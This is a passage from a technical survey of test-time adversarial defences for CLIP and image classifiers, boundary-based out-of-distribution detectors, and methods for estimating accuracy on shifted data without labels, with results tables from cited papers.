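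On Caltech101, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, MAC kept 80.6% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255, while TTC kept 26.3%. The difference was small under a one-step attack with a budget of 1/255, where MAC kept 82.0% and TTC kept 78.8%. Averaged over ten datasets, accuracy under the 100-step attack was 45.2% for MAC and 6.8% for TTC. MAC takes 0.14 seconds per image, compared with 0.06 for CLIP alone.

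The small geometric changes account for most of this. Without them, MAC's average fell from 45.2% to 6.0%, while removing any other alteration lowered it by at most three points. The attacker had tuned the perturbation to the exact position of every pixel, so even a slight rotation or shift probably disrupts it.

An attacker who knows about MAC can include such alterations in the attack. Kim and Um tested this by running the whole defence at every attack step and treating it as an identity function when computing gradients. MAC's average fell from 45.2% to 17.5%, still above TTC's 2.4% on the same attack. The 17.5% is a more relevant estimate of MAC's robustness than the 45.2%, but it is only an upper bound because the attack used a single restart and approximate gradients.

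Published figures for TTC also vary widely. Kim and Um report 26.3% on Caltech101, but *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.6% with the same dataset, CLIP version, attack budget and number of attack steps. The number of counterattack steps may explain the difference, since extra steps tend to raise accuracy under strong attacks and lower it on clean images. TTC's clean accuracy on ImageNet is consistent with this explanation, at 51.8% in Kim and Um's tests and 35.4% in those of Liu and colleagues.

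### Higher accuracy with an attack than without one

Liu and colleagues proposed directional bias-guided defence (DBD), which alters the image rather than searching for a perturbation. It alters the image in 31 ways, such as cropping, compression and blurring, and keeps the 16 versions with the most certain predictions. If the image is clean, the embeddings of these versions tend to scatter around the original embedding. If an attacker has used PGD on the image, the embeddings tend to move in the same direction. DBD scores this agreement by averaging the cosine similarity between each movement and the mean direction. If the score is above 0.8, it moves the original embedding in the mean direction by 2.5 times the average distance. Otherwise, it uses the average of the altered embeddings.

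Under the same strong PGD attack, DBD's average accuracy over ten datasets was 91.3%, compared with 64.1% on clean images. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the images unchanged, so this was a poor attack on DBD.

The attack leaked information about the true labels to DBD. PGD used each image's true label to choose a direction away from the right class, and DBD recovered that direction and reversed it. This corrected even images that CLIP had misclassified before the attack. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by attacking images with CLIP's own predictions in place of the true labels, on six datasets and a larger version of CLIP. In this test, DBD's accuracy was 66.8%, just below CLIP's clean accuracy of 67.5%.

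This is still an impressive recovery from ordinary PGD, but it shows how much DBD depends on the particular trace PGD leaves. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker has CLIP's public weights and knows nothing about the defence. That may be realistic for a private system, but the high accuracy does not carry over to an attacker who suspects such a defence.

### A comparison from September 2026

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, compared several of these methods with their own, BaP. BaP edits one layer of CLIP so that the typical change an attack causes inside the network produces a strong signal in a chosen direction. If the signal is above a threshold, BaP takes two steps to move the image's embedding away from its starting point, as TTC does, and one step towards the usual activations of clean images.

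The comparison also includes R-TPT, which adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each image to make its predictions more certain, then combines the predictions for several altered copies of the image. The table shows accuracy for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. The first two columns are averages over 16 datasets. The next two show accuracy under a stronger attack, for six general datasets, such as ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and for four fine-grained ones, such as pet breeds and car models.

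| Method | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | Stronger attack, general | Stronger attack, fine-grained | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 63.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3 ms |
| Hedge Defense | 61.0% | 11.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 187 ms |
| Anti-adversaries | 61.2% | 34.4% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 32 ms |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 34 ms |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 28.4% | 42.8% | 176 ms |
| BaP | 61.1% | 52.3% | 35.3% | 17.4% | 31 ms |

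The PGD attack used ten steps. The stronger attack used 50 steps and a budget of 4/255. Wang and colleagues call it AutoAttack, but they used only a targeted version of AutoAttack's PGD component, so the full set of attacks might have lowered the figures further.

Hedge Defense, anti-adversaries and TTC all raised accuracy under the weak attack, but had almost none left under the stronger one. Many comparisons use only the weak attack. For example, Fu and Zhang's survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ranks defences only by accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 1/255. In its table, TTC has 65.8% accuracy on Caltech101, more than twice its accuracy under Kim and Um's stronger attack.

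The 34.4% for anti-adversaries is surprising, because pushing an already attacked image deeper into its predicted region should not change its label. One likely explanation is that the steps are too large for CLIP. Xing and colleagues adapted the defence to CLIP and tested it with a budget of 4/255, while the weak attack moved each pixel value by at most 1/255. A large step can overshoot the small wrong region and land in another, which may be the correct one. If so, the defence worked here for a different reason than its designers intended.

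In this comparison, only BaP was tested against an adaptive attack. The attack was designed to make CLIP's prediction wrong while keeping BaP's signal below the threshold, and it reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2%. It targeted the detector and the edited network but not the three correction steps, so a more complete attack could probably lower accuracy further.

BaP helped much less with LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder. Two attacks with a larger budget of 16/255 changed how LLaVA describes a picture. BaP raised the average caption score from 21.1 to 24.6 out of 100 under one attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 under the other.

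### Attacks on the measurement

TTC, MAC, DBD, BaP and *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) all measure a property of the input to decide whether, or how strongly, to correct it. *ReACT-CLIP* combines how much the embedding moves under noise with how unstable the prediction is. It reports accuracy up to 46.5 points higher than the best competing defence.

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies this shared design as the main weakness. It re-tested six recent CLIP defences, each of which relied on a measurement that was supposed to differ between clean and attacked images. All six failed under basic adaptive attacks, and their reported robustness was substantially too high. The abstract does not name the six, so the result does not show that any particular method described here has failed.

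However, the argument applies to all of them. Researchers usually choose the measurement by comparing clean images with images from a standard attack, which is optimised only to cause a wrong label, not to keep the measurement normal. An attacker who knows the measurement can look for a misclassified image with a normal measurement. Against TTC, for example, the attacker would look for a misclassified image whose embedding moves by at least 0.2 of its length under noise. TTC would then add only random noise, which on its own corrects few attacked images.

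The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD, produces attacked images with a wider range of measurements, so the defence can no longer reliably separate them from clean ones. It takes little compute because it does not need gradients through the whole defence, and it can be added to existing attacks. In tests on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of various defences.

Adjusting the threshold would not solve this problem. If attacked and clean images can have the same measurement, a stricter threshold catches more attacks only by altering more clean images, and TTC's ten-point loss on ImageNet shows how much harm that can do. Hedge Defense treats every input the same way, so it cannot leave clean images unaltered, and the re-test by Croce and colleagues shows that this approach does not guarantee robustness either.

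### Accuracy on naturally shifted images

Kim and Um also tested several methods on unattacked images from four shifted versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, described earlier, contain difficult photographs and renditions respectively. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the original 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-S contains sketches. The table includes MTA, which combines the embeddings of up to 127 altered copies of an image without a counterattack.

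| Method | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 30.4% | 55.0% | 65.4% | 39.8% |
| TTC | 30.0% | 49.2% | 61.3% | 35.3% |
| MAC | 29.1% | 54.8% | 65.5% | 39.6% |
| R-TPT | 37.1% | 57.8% | 69.0% | 40.4% |
| MTA | 37.9% | 58.1% | 69.2% | 41.8% |

Neither counterattack method gave a real improvement under natural shift. TTC lowered accuracy on all four sets, by as much as 5.8 points, and MAC's accuracy stayed close to that of CLIP alone. MAC's weighting is designed to leave unattacked images mostly unchanged, so it can do little to correct errors not caused by an attack.

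The two methods that combine predictions or embeddings from many altered copies did better than CLIP alone on every set, by more than six points on ImageNet-A. In tests by Liu and colleagues, DBD also raised accuracy on all four sets, by 1.8 to 3.4 points, which they attribute to using altered copies and selecting the most certain ones. These methods can be slow. In Kim and Um's tests, MTA and R-TPT each took almost seven seconds per image, more than 100 times as long as CLIP alone.

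TTC did raise accuracy on one unusual kind of unattacked image, the satellite pictures in EuroSAT, from 42.6% to 53.2% in tests by Xing and colleagues. But random noise alone also gave 53.2%, so the counterattack contributed nothing to this gain.

The test sets for TTC, MAC, DBD and BaP do not include ImageNet-C or randomly rotated images, so whether any of these methods would match DRQ's gains on rotated images is unknown.

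## Detecting attacked and unfamiliar inputs from the boundary around them

A detector decides whether to trust the classifier's label but doesn't change it. A system can send flagged inputs to a person or a slower model. Papers report detection rates above 95% for detectors that use the nearby boundary to identify attacked inputs, but attackers who knew how the detectors worked got past the two that outside researchers re-tested. For unfamiliar inputs, measuring the distance to the boundary in the network's last layer works fairly well and takes almost no extra time, though it misses many of them.

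### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input x a score S(x) and compares the score with a threshold τ to decide whether to flag the input. For attacked inputs, the detection rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Moving the threshold to catch more attacked or unfamiliar inputs also flags more normal ones, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

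An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, and in detection tests it usually belongs to none of the known classes. Papers on OOD detection tend to count familiar inputs as positives, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) follows this convention. Its main measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower values are better.

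The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input has a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose four familiar images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The familiar image scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 92%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

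AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so it can rank two detectors differently from FPR95.

### The boundary curves around an attacked image

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* measured how the decision boundary curves at the point closest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In most directions the boundary was almost flat. In the few directions where it was clearly curved, it bent away from the image more often than towards it.

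When an attacker has pushed an image just across this boundary, the boundary as seen from that side bends towards the image and partly surrounds it. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), the published version of this work, defines the sign of the curvature relative to the image, so the average curvature is negative for a clean image and positive for an attacked one. The vote over a cube depends on the same geometry.

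The detector estimates the average curvature without finding the boundary itself:

1. For each label i other than the predicted one, take F_i, the logit of label i minus the logit of the predicted label.
2. Draw random directions and remove from each the part that points straight towards the boundary. Measure the second derivative of F_i along what remains and divide by the length of the gradient of F_i.
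3. Average over all directions and labels. If the result is above a threshold, flag the image and return the label with the highest curvature as the likely original.

A positive value means that small sideways steps, in whichever direction, tend to raise another label's score relative to the predicted one.

On two small CIFAR-10 networks, the sign of the average curvature alone correctly identified 94% to 97% of clean images and 93% to 96% of attacked ones. (The table with these figures reverses the signs given in the text, apparently by mistake.) On ImageNet, the detector was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet at the best threshold. It recovered the original label for 92% of attacked images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

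All of these attacked images came from DeepFool, which stops as soon as it crosses the boundary. When the researchers multiplied the perturbations by 2 and by 5, detection became less accurate because the images had moved away from the part of the boundary whose curvature the method uses to detect them. They suggested combining the method with detectors that work better on large perturbations. They did not test an attack designed to avoid detection, though continuing past the boundary would partly do this.

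The asymmetry appears to be real, since Paiton and colleagues, using a different measure of curvature, also found that the boundary tends to bend away from clean images on ordinarily trained networks. But adversarial training made the boundary flatter, so the detector would probably have a weaker signal on the networks that most need defending. Curvature is also awkward to measure in common architectures. In a network made only of linear layers and ReLU units, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so one has to compare gradients a small step apart, and the result may depend on the step size. Paiton and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth function for their curvature measurements.

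### How the scores respond to noise

*The Odds are Odd* detects attacks by adding random noise to an input and checking whether the scores move consistently towards one particular other label. This is a smaller effect than a vote over noisy copies needs, since the vote corrects a label only if noise changes the winning label for most copies.

Let y be the predicted label, z another label, and f_y and f_z their logits. The test measures how much noise η changes the gap between them:

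g_{y,z}(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

The test averages this over many noise samples, subtracts the mean for clean training images labelled y, and divides by their standard deviation. If the result exceeds a threshold τ_{y,z} for any label z, it flags the image. The simplest correction is to return the label whose result exceeds its threshold by the most.

Suppose an attacker has altered an image of a cat so that the classifier gives a logit of 8 for "dog" and 7 for "cat". Averaged over noisy copies of the image, the logits are 7.0 for "dog" and 6.8 for "cat". The "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit has therefore risen by 0.8, from −1 to −0.2. If the change for clean dogs averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standardised value is 3.5, well outside the usual range. "Dog" still has the highest average logit, so a vote over the noisy copies would probably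 return the wrong label, but the test can detect the attack and suggest "cat".

Noise tends to favour the original label because an attacked image remains very close to its original. For PGD with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the distance between the two was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. The paper also found that moderate noise raised the probability of the original class but generally did not make it the highest, so noise alone did not correct these images.

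The next table gives the reported detection rates.

| Classifier and attack | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, PGD | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer network, PGD | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer network, L2 Carlini-Wagner | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, five networks, PGD | 99.6% to 99.9% | 0.3% to 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, attack aware of the test | 71.4% | 4.5% |

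With an additional classifier trained to correct the labels, the WideResNet reached 92.7% accuracy on PGD images and 96.0% on clean ones.

The most informative row is the last, where the attack averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image so that added noise would not change the wrong label. More than a quarter of the attacked images went undetected, and accuracy after correction fell to 56.0%. The paper concluded that even an attacker who knows about the detector cannot evade it, but its own results contradict this.

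### What the re-tests found

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* circumvented the noise test. It traces the problem to "a common misconception" that unusual features of images from standard attacks will show up in every adversarial example. PGD normally doesn't optimize how the scores respond to noise, but an attacker can add that response to the attack's objective. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes the successful attack as PGD with a custom loss. The earlier noise-averaged attack had only tried to keep the wrong label under noise, whereas evading the test requires the whole response to noise to look normal.

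In 2019, Hu, Yu and colleagues tried to close this gap with a detector that checks two conditions. The classifier's output must hardly change when random noise is added to the image, and a gradient attack must be able to change the image's label within a few steps. Clean images usually meet both conditions on ordinary networks. An attacked image just past the boundary should fail the first condition, and pushing it deep enough into the wrong region to pass the first should make it fail the second.

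An image can be both stable under noise and easy to attack, as clean images are, because random steps rarely cross even a close boundary. The wrong region can also contain such points, and the re-test found them by moving confidently misclassified images back towards the boundary.

Such points are probably common. Measurements by Paiton and colleagues contradict the idea that sharp spikes in the boundary cause adversarial examples, for which they name the 2019 paper as a source. An attacker therefore has many ways to cross the boundary, and probably many places to stop.

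### Distance to the boundary in the last layer

Unfamiliar inputs usually don't come from an attacker, so detectors for them can use simpler measurements. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2023) measures distances using a network's features, the list of numbers z that its last layer receives, instead of images. Because that layer is linear, the exact distance formula for linear classifiers applies to it.

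If the network predicts label y, the distance to the boundary with label c is

D(z, c) = |(w_y − w_c) · z + (b_y − b_c)| / ‖w_y − w_c‖

where w and b are the last layer's weights and biases. The detector, called fDBD, averages these distances over all the other labels and divides by the distance from z to μ, the mean of the training features:

S(x) = (1/(C − 1)) · Σ_{c ≠ y} D(z, c) / ‖z − μ‖

Here C is the number of classes. A low score marks the input as unfamiliar.

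In this example, three classes have weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 0), all biases are zero, and the training mean is at the origin. The table compares two features that are equally far from the mean.

| Quantity | z = (3, 1) | z = (2.4, 2.06) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 6, 2, −6 | 4.8, 4.12, −4.8 |
| Distance to boundary with class 2 | 1.41 | 0.24 |
| Distance to boundary with class 3 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
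| Average distance | 2.21 | 1.32 |
| Distance from the mean | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Score | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The network assigns both to class 1, but the second lies close to the boundary with class 2 and gets a much lower score.

The formula can underestimate the distance to a label's region when another label's region lies in between. For example, from (3, 1), the boundary between classes 1 and 3 is 3 units away, at (0, 1). Class 2 has the highest score at that point, so the nearest point of class 3's region is the origin, 3.16 units away. Liu and Qin prove that the formula never overestimates the distance to a label's region and is exact for the nearest boundary. In their measurements, the relative error was below 1.5%.

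With linear boundaries, features farther from the mean tend to be farther from every boundary, whether or not the input is familiar. Dividing by ‖z − μ‖ corrects for this. Doubling the second feature to (4.8, 4.12) doubles its average distance to 2.64, more than the 2.21 of the clear class 1 example, though the doubled feature is no less ambiguous. After division, its score is still 0.42. On ImageNet, dividing raised the average AUROC from 86.5% to 89.3%. Distance from the mean alone had an average AUROC of 52%, close to guessing.

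Liu and Qin also give a theoretical argument for comparing features at equal distances from the mean. They model each class as a round cloud of features, with the clouds spread evenly around the mean, and assume that unfamiliar features lie outside the dense part of every cloud. Within a certain range of distances from the mean, familiar features are then farther from the nearest boundary on average than unfamiliar features at the same distance. This result depends heavily on the assumption about where unfamiliar features lie, which may not hold for real data.

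### Results for fDBD

Liu and Qin tested the detector on four sets of unfamiliar images for each classifier. The sets for CIFAR-10 included house numbers and textures, and those for ImageNet included plants, animals and scenes. The table gives FPR95 followed by AUROC, each averaged over the four sets. KNN uses the distance from an input's features to their nearest neighbours among the training features, and ViM combines the logits with the part of the input's features that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

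| Classifier | Softmax confidence | KNN | ViM | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 60.78% / 90.14% | 33.66% / 94.15% | 32.24% / 94.05% | 31.09% / 94.20% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 66.95% / 81.99% | 53.97% / 85.01% | 62.91% / 85.93% | 51.19% / 89.26% |

fDBD clearly beats softmax confidence on both datasets. Its advantage over KNN and ViM on CIFAR-10 is too small to matter much. On a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of image network, its average AUROC was 92.89%, compared with 92.77% for ViM.

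The stronger argument for fDBD is its speed. The CIFAR-10 classifier took 0.53 milliseconds per image with or without fDBD, because the logits are already available and the lengths ‖w_y − w_c‖ can be computed in advance. Finding the same distances by iterative optimisation took 992 milliseconds. KNN raised the total to 1.95 milliseconds and also needs the stored training features, whereas fDBD needs only their mean.

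At an FPR95 of 51%, the detector still accepts about half of the unfamiliar images. Clipping or rescaling the features before scoring reduces this considerably, and one such method, Scale, lowered fDBD's FPR95 on ImageNet to 20.85%. Scale works about as well with a score computed from the logits alone, so most of that improvement does not depend on measuring distances to the boundary.

### Counterfactual distance

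Stoica and colleagues keep the structure of fDBD's score but replace each distance D(z, c) with the distance to a counterfactual, an example that the classifier gives label c. The simplest version, NNCE, uses the nearest training example with that label. A second version, NICE, starts from such an example and mixes its features with the input's to find a closer one. Both normally run on last-layer features, because searching among whole images would take longer.

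The next table again gives FPR95 and AUROC, averaged over four unfamiliar datasets and three training runs. All the classifiers are ResNet-18 networks.

| Classifier | Softmax confidence | fDBD | NICE | NNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.54% / 90.68% | 23.81% / 93.16% | 25.80% / 93.50% | 29.47% / 91.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.98% / 79.32% | 51.42% / 81.95% | 22.30% / 95.28% | 13.79% / 97.05% |
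| ImageNet-200 | 45.28% / 87.01% | 35.01% / 90.21% | Not tested | 33.55% / 92.55% |

On CIFAR-10, fDBD has the better FPR95 and NICE has the better AUROC. On CIFAR-100, counterfactual distance does far better than every other method tested. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, NNCE's small gain in FPR95 over fDBD comes entirely from one dataset, OpenImage-O, where NNCE accepts 1.55% of unfamiliar images and fDBD accepts 27.20%. On the other three datasets, fDBD has the lower average FPR95, 37.6% compared with 44.2% for NNCE.

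Stoica and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more accurate distance to the boundary, but this is probably not why it occurs. fDBD's distances are already within 1.5% of the true ones, and the nearest training example with another label usually lies well beyond the boundary. They acknowledge that nearest-neighbour distances are coarse. The gain more likely comes from information about where the training examples are. That explanation is also incomplete, because KNN uses training examples too and its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 53.33%. The CIFAR-100 result needs an independent repeat, because FPR95 is 0.04% on one dataset and the gain has no clear explanation.

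On CIFAR-100, NNCE took 8.74 milliseconds per image on a 28-core processor. Searching only the 50 most likely labels cut this to 4.53 milliseconds and raised FPR95 only from 13.79% to 14.06%. With 25 labels, it took 2.24 milliseconds and FPR95 was 14.93%. These times are not directly comparable with fDBD's 0.53 milliseconds, which Liu and Qin measured on a graphics card and which includes running the classifier.

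The method takes extra time, but it can show a person why it flagged an image. Stoica and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which it labelled 3. The nearest training examples included a 2 that was closer than any 3, and none of them looked much like the input. The network also labelled an oddly written 5 as a 0, and the nearest example with a label other than 0 was a 5. A person could use these comparisons to tell a new kind of object from an unusual example of a known one, but two hand-picked digits are not enough to establish how often this works.

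In the two tables, softmax confidence has an FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 60.78% in Liu and Qin's tests and 31.54% in those of Stoica and colleagues, although both used the same architecture and the same four unfamiliar datasets. Different training runs therefore changed the result by as much as fDBD did.

### Where fDBD ranks on different networks

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares 22 detection scores on a VGG-13 network trained from scratch in three ways and on a fine-tuned ViT. It uses four training datasets and sorts the unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far groups by their similarity to the training data, measured with CLIP. For each setting, it reports the best score and those that a statistical test could not distinguish from it.

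On VGG-13, fDBD was often in the leading group for mid and far datasets, and for two of the three training methods it was among the scores that appeared there most often. For near datasets, simpler scores based on the size of the logits did better. On the fine-tuned ViT, fDBD was not among the main winners. Most of the leading scores there measured how poorly the main directions of the training data reconstruct an input's features.

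This differs from Liu and Qin's ViT result, where fDBD had the highest average AUROC. However, they compared it with only two other scores, and it led by 0.12 points, so both results are consistent with fDBD being a good but not outstanding choice for such networks. The training data also differed, as Liu and Qin fine-tuned on ImageNet.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect the rankings to how tightly each class's features cluster and how well the class means align with the last layer's weights. Both the clustering and the alignment were much stronger in VGG-13 than in the ViT. They then used eight such measurements, without any unfamiliar data, to shortlist scores for a new network. When they moved from VGG-13 to ResNet-18, the best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best available result than the strongest single fixed choice did. On ImageNet networks and ViTs, however,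 a random shortlist of the same size did about as well, so users of those networks still have no reliable way to choose a detector in advance.

### Comparing gradients for different labels

Most detectors target either attacks or unfamiliar inputs, but geometric gradient analysis targets both. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues proposed it in 2021, before Schwinn's work on Decision Region Quantification. For each possible label, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as if that label were correct. It then calculates the cosine similarity between each pair of gradients and uses the resulting table to judge whether the prediction is trustworthy. It does not require retraining the classifier.

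The gradients cannot point in just any combination of directions. With the usual cross-entropy loss and softmax probabilities p_i, they satisfy

Σ_i p_i · g_i = 0

so the gradient for the predicted label always points opposite to the weighted average of the others. With only two labels, the two gradients are exactly opposite for every input, and their cosine similarity is always −1. The method can therefore learn something only from the relations among three or more labels, such as whether the changes that would make a picture more like a cat would also make it more like a dog.

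Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues reported that their method detected both unfamiliar and attacked inputs better than earlier methods, including under adaptive attacks. They designed these attacks themselves, as did the noise test's inventors, who had also reported reasonable detection under theirs. The method computes one gradient per label, so it is much slower than fDBD when there are many classes, but it takes less computation than Decision Region Quantification, which needs 40 gradient steps per label.

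### Do shifted inputs lie near a boundary?

Whether a short distance to the boundary indicates a problem depends on where one measures it. In pixel space, a short distance is normal for an ordinarily trained network and does not indicate a problem, because almost all clean images lie near a boundary. Paiton and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks had classified correctly and searched for a boundary around each. For an ordinarily trained network, they found one within an L2 distance of 0.1 for 46 images and within 0.25 for 98. For an adversarially trained network, they found one within 0.25 for only 12 images and within 1.0 for 60.

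Attacked images are not necessarily closer to a decision boundary than clean ones. In the measurements for *The Odds are Odd*, clean images were slightly closer than PGD images, because PGD keeps perturbing an image after the predicted label has changed. This is why the curvature and noise tests use the shape of the decision regions around an image.

In the last layer, the premise holds on average for unfamiliar inputs, but their scores overlap heavily with those of familiar inputs. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ImageNet photographs, fDBD also accepts 40% of the plant and animal images and 66% of the images from Places, a collection of scenes.

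Some confident errors lie far from every boundary. In the three-class example, suppose an unfamiliar input produces the feature (30, 1), far beyond any training example. Its average distance to the boundaries is 25.3 and its distance from the mean is 30.0, so its score is 0.84, higher than the 0.70 of the clear class 1 example. The boundary extends to infinity, and fDBD does not measure where the training data ends.

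The opposite mistake is to flag a familiar input that the classifier labels correctly. Similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier, may share a boundary that runs close to many ordinary photographs of both. Averaging the boundary distances over all labels makes this mistake less likely, because with 1,000 classes, one very short distance lowers the average by only about 0.1%. Liu and Qin found that detection improved as they included more boundaries.

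The same averaging makes fDBD less suitable for finding ordinary mistakes. A photograph that the classifier scores almost equally for two breeds may still be far from the boundaries with the other 998 classes and get a high fDBD score. In tests by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, scores based on softmax probabilities were best at separating wrong predictions from right ones on familiar data, for both VGG-13 and the ViT. A system meant to catch both unfamiliar inputs and ordinary errors may therefore need two scores.

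The tests of fDBD and counterfactual distance used images of new kinds of things, not blurred or rotated images of known ones. A blurred dog still has a correct label, and the classifier may get it right, so flagging every blurred image would discard correct predictions. These papers do not test how well the scores separate the blurred images that a classifier gets wrong from those it gets right.

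## Predicting a model's accuracy on new data without labels

The owner of a classifier often needs to know how many of its predictions on a new dataset are wrong. One way to estimate this is to make small changes to each input and count how often the predicted label stays the same. This ranks models by accuracy fairly well on many photo datasets, but methods based on confidence or on agreement between models do at least as well overall. All these methods can fail badly when a model is consistently wrong.

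### Why no method works for every shift

The usual setting includes a trained classifier, labelled validation data from the original source and unlabelled data from the new one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy for every kind of shift in this setting, because unlabelled inputs do not show whether the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

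Suppose a classifier calls a patient ill when a blood marker is high. At the first hospital, half the patients are ill, and the marker is high in 90% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones, so accuracy is 75%. At a second hospital, the unlabelled data show that the marker is high in 80% of patients, which is consistent with more than one accuracy. If the marker is still high in 90% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones, 80% of the patients are ill and accuracy is 84%. If instead patients with a given marker level are as likely to be ill as at the first hospital, accuracy is about 72.5%.

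Every method therefore relies on an assumption about the shift. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods commonly assume that a given input is as likely to have each label after the shift as before it, which would make 72.5% the correct estimate here.

### Average confidence and confidence thresholds

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence. This would be correct if the classifier were calibrated, meaning it was right on 80% of the predictions it made with 80% confidence, and so on. Deep networks are usually overconfident. Temperature scaling reduces this overconfidence by dividing the logits by a constant fitted on validation data. For example, dividing logits of 2, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence from 67% to 51%.

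A constant that suits the validation data may not suit the new data. For an ImageNet network tested on corrupted images, Garg and colleagues found that average confidence differed from accuracy by 24.6 points before temperature scaling and by 8.5 points after it.

"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses confidence only to sort predictions. ATC sets a threshold so that the share of validation images with confidence below it equals the validation error. The share of new images below the same threshold is the predicted error. For example, if a classifier has 90% validation accuracy and 10% of validation images have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of the new images fall below it, ATC predicts 75% accuracy. On corrupted ImageNet images, this version of ATC was off by 2.5 percentage points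 after temperature scaling.

ATC did much worse when the new data contained unfamiliar varieties of the known classes. On four such tests, its average error ranged from 7 to 18 points, even with the better of its two confidence measures.

### Agreement between models

Another approach compares the predictions of several models. If two models give an image different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between neural networks often changes under shift in almost the same way as accuracy. They use this in three steps:

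1. For each pair of models, measure how often the two agree on the original data and on the new data.
2. Fit a line, Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(original agreement) + b, where Φ⁻¹ is the same inverse normal function as in randomized smoothing.
3. Put a model's accuracy on the original data into this line to predict its accuracy on the new data.

For foggy CIFAR-10 images, the fitted line had a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A model with 95% accuracy on ordinary images would therefore have a predicted accuracy of 88.3% in fog, compared with 87.4% from the line fitted to the true accuracies.

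The table shows the average error of each estimate in percentage points. The last column uses a refined version of the method that also accounts for how often the model agrees with the others.

| New data | Average confidence | ATC | Agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 4.51 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 4.47 | 1.78 | 1.45 |
| FMoW, satellite images from other times and regions | 2.89 | 1.53 | 1.30 |
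| RxRx1, cell images from other experiments | 2.46 | 2.97 | 0.27 |
| Camelyon17, tissue images from other hospitals | 13.30 | 11.93 | 5.47 |
| iWildCam, photographs from other wildlife cameras | 4.46 | 12.12 | 4.95 |

The owner can also sometimes tell without labels that the agreement method is likely to fail, because the agreement points do not lie close to a line, as happened on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The method needs at least three models, but these can be copies saved during a single training run, though the errors are then somewhat larger.

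### Neighbourhood invariance

In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, Ng and colleagues proposed a measure that needs only one model and no labels. They apply several transformations to each input, such as small crops or colour changes, and record how often the predicted label stays the same. The model's score is the average over all inputs. The method resembles Cao and Gong's vote, but it measures how stable the predictions are instead of correcting them.

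Here is an example with three images and five transformed copies of each.

| True label | Model's label | Labels of the five copies | Share unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | Dog, dog, dog, dog, dog | 1.0 |
| Cat | Cat | Cat, dog, cat, fox, cat | 0.6 |
| Bus | Truck | Truck, truck, bus, truck, truck | 0.8 |

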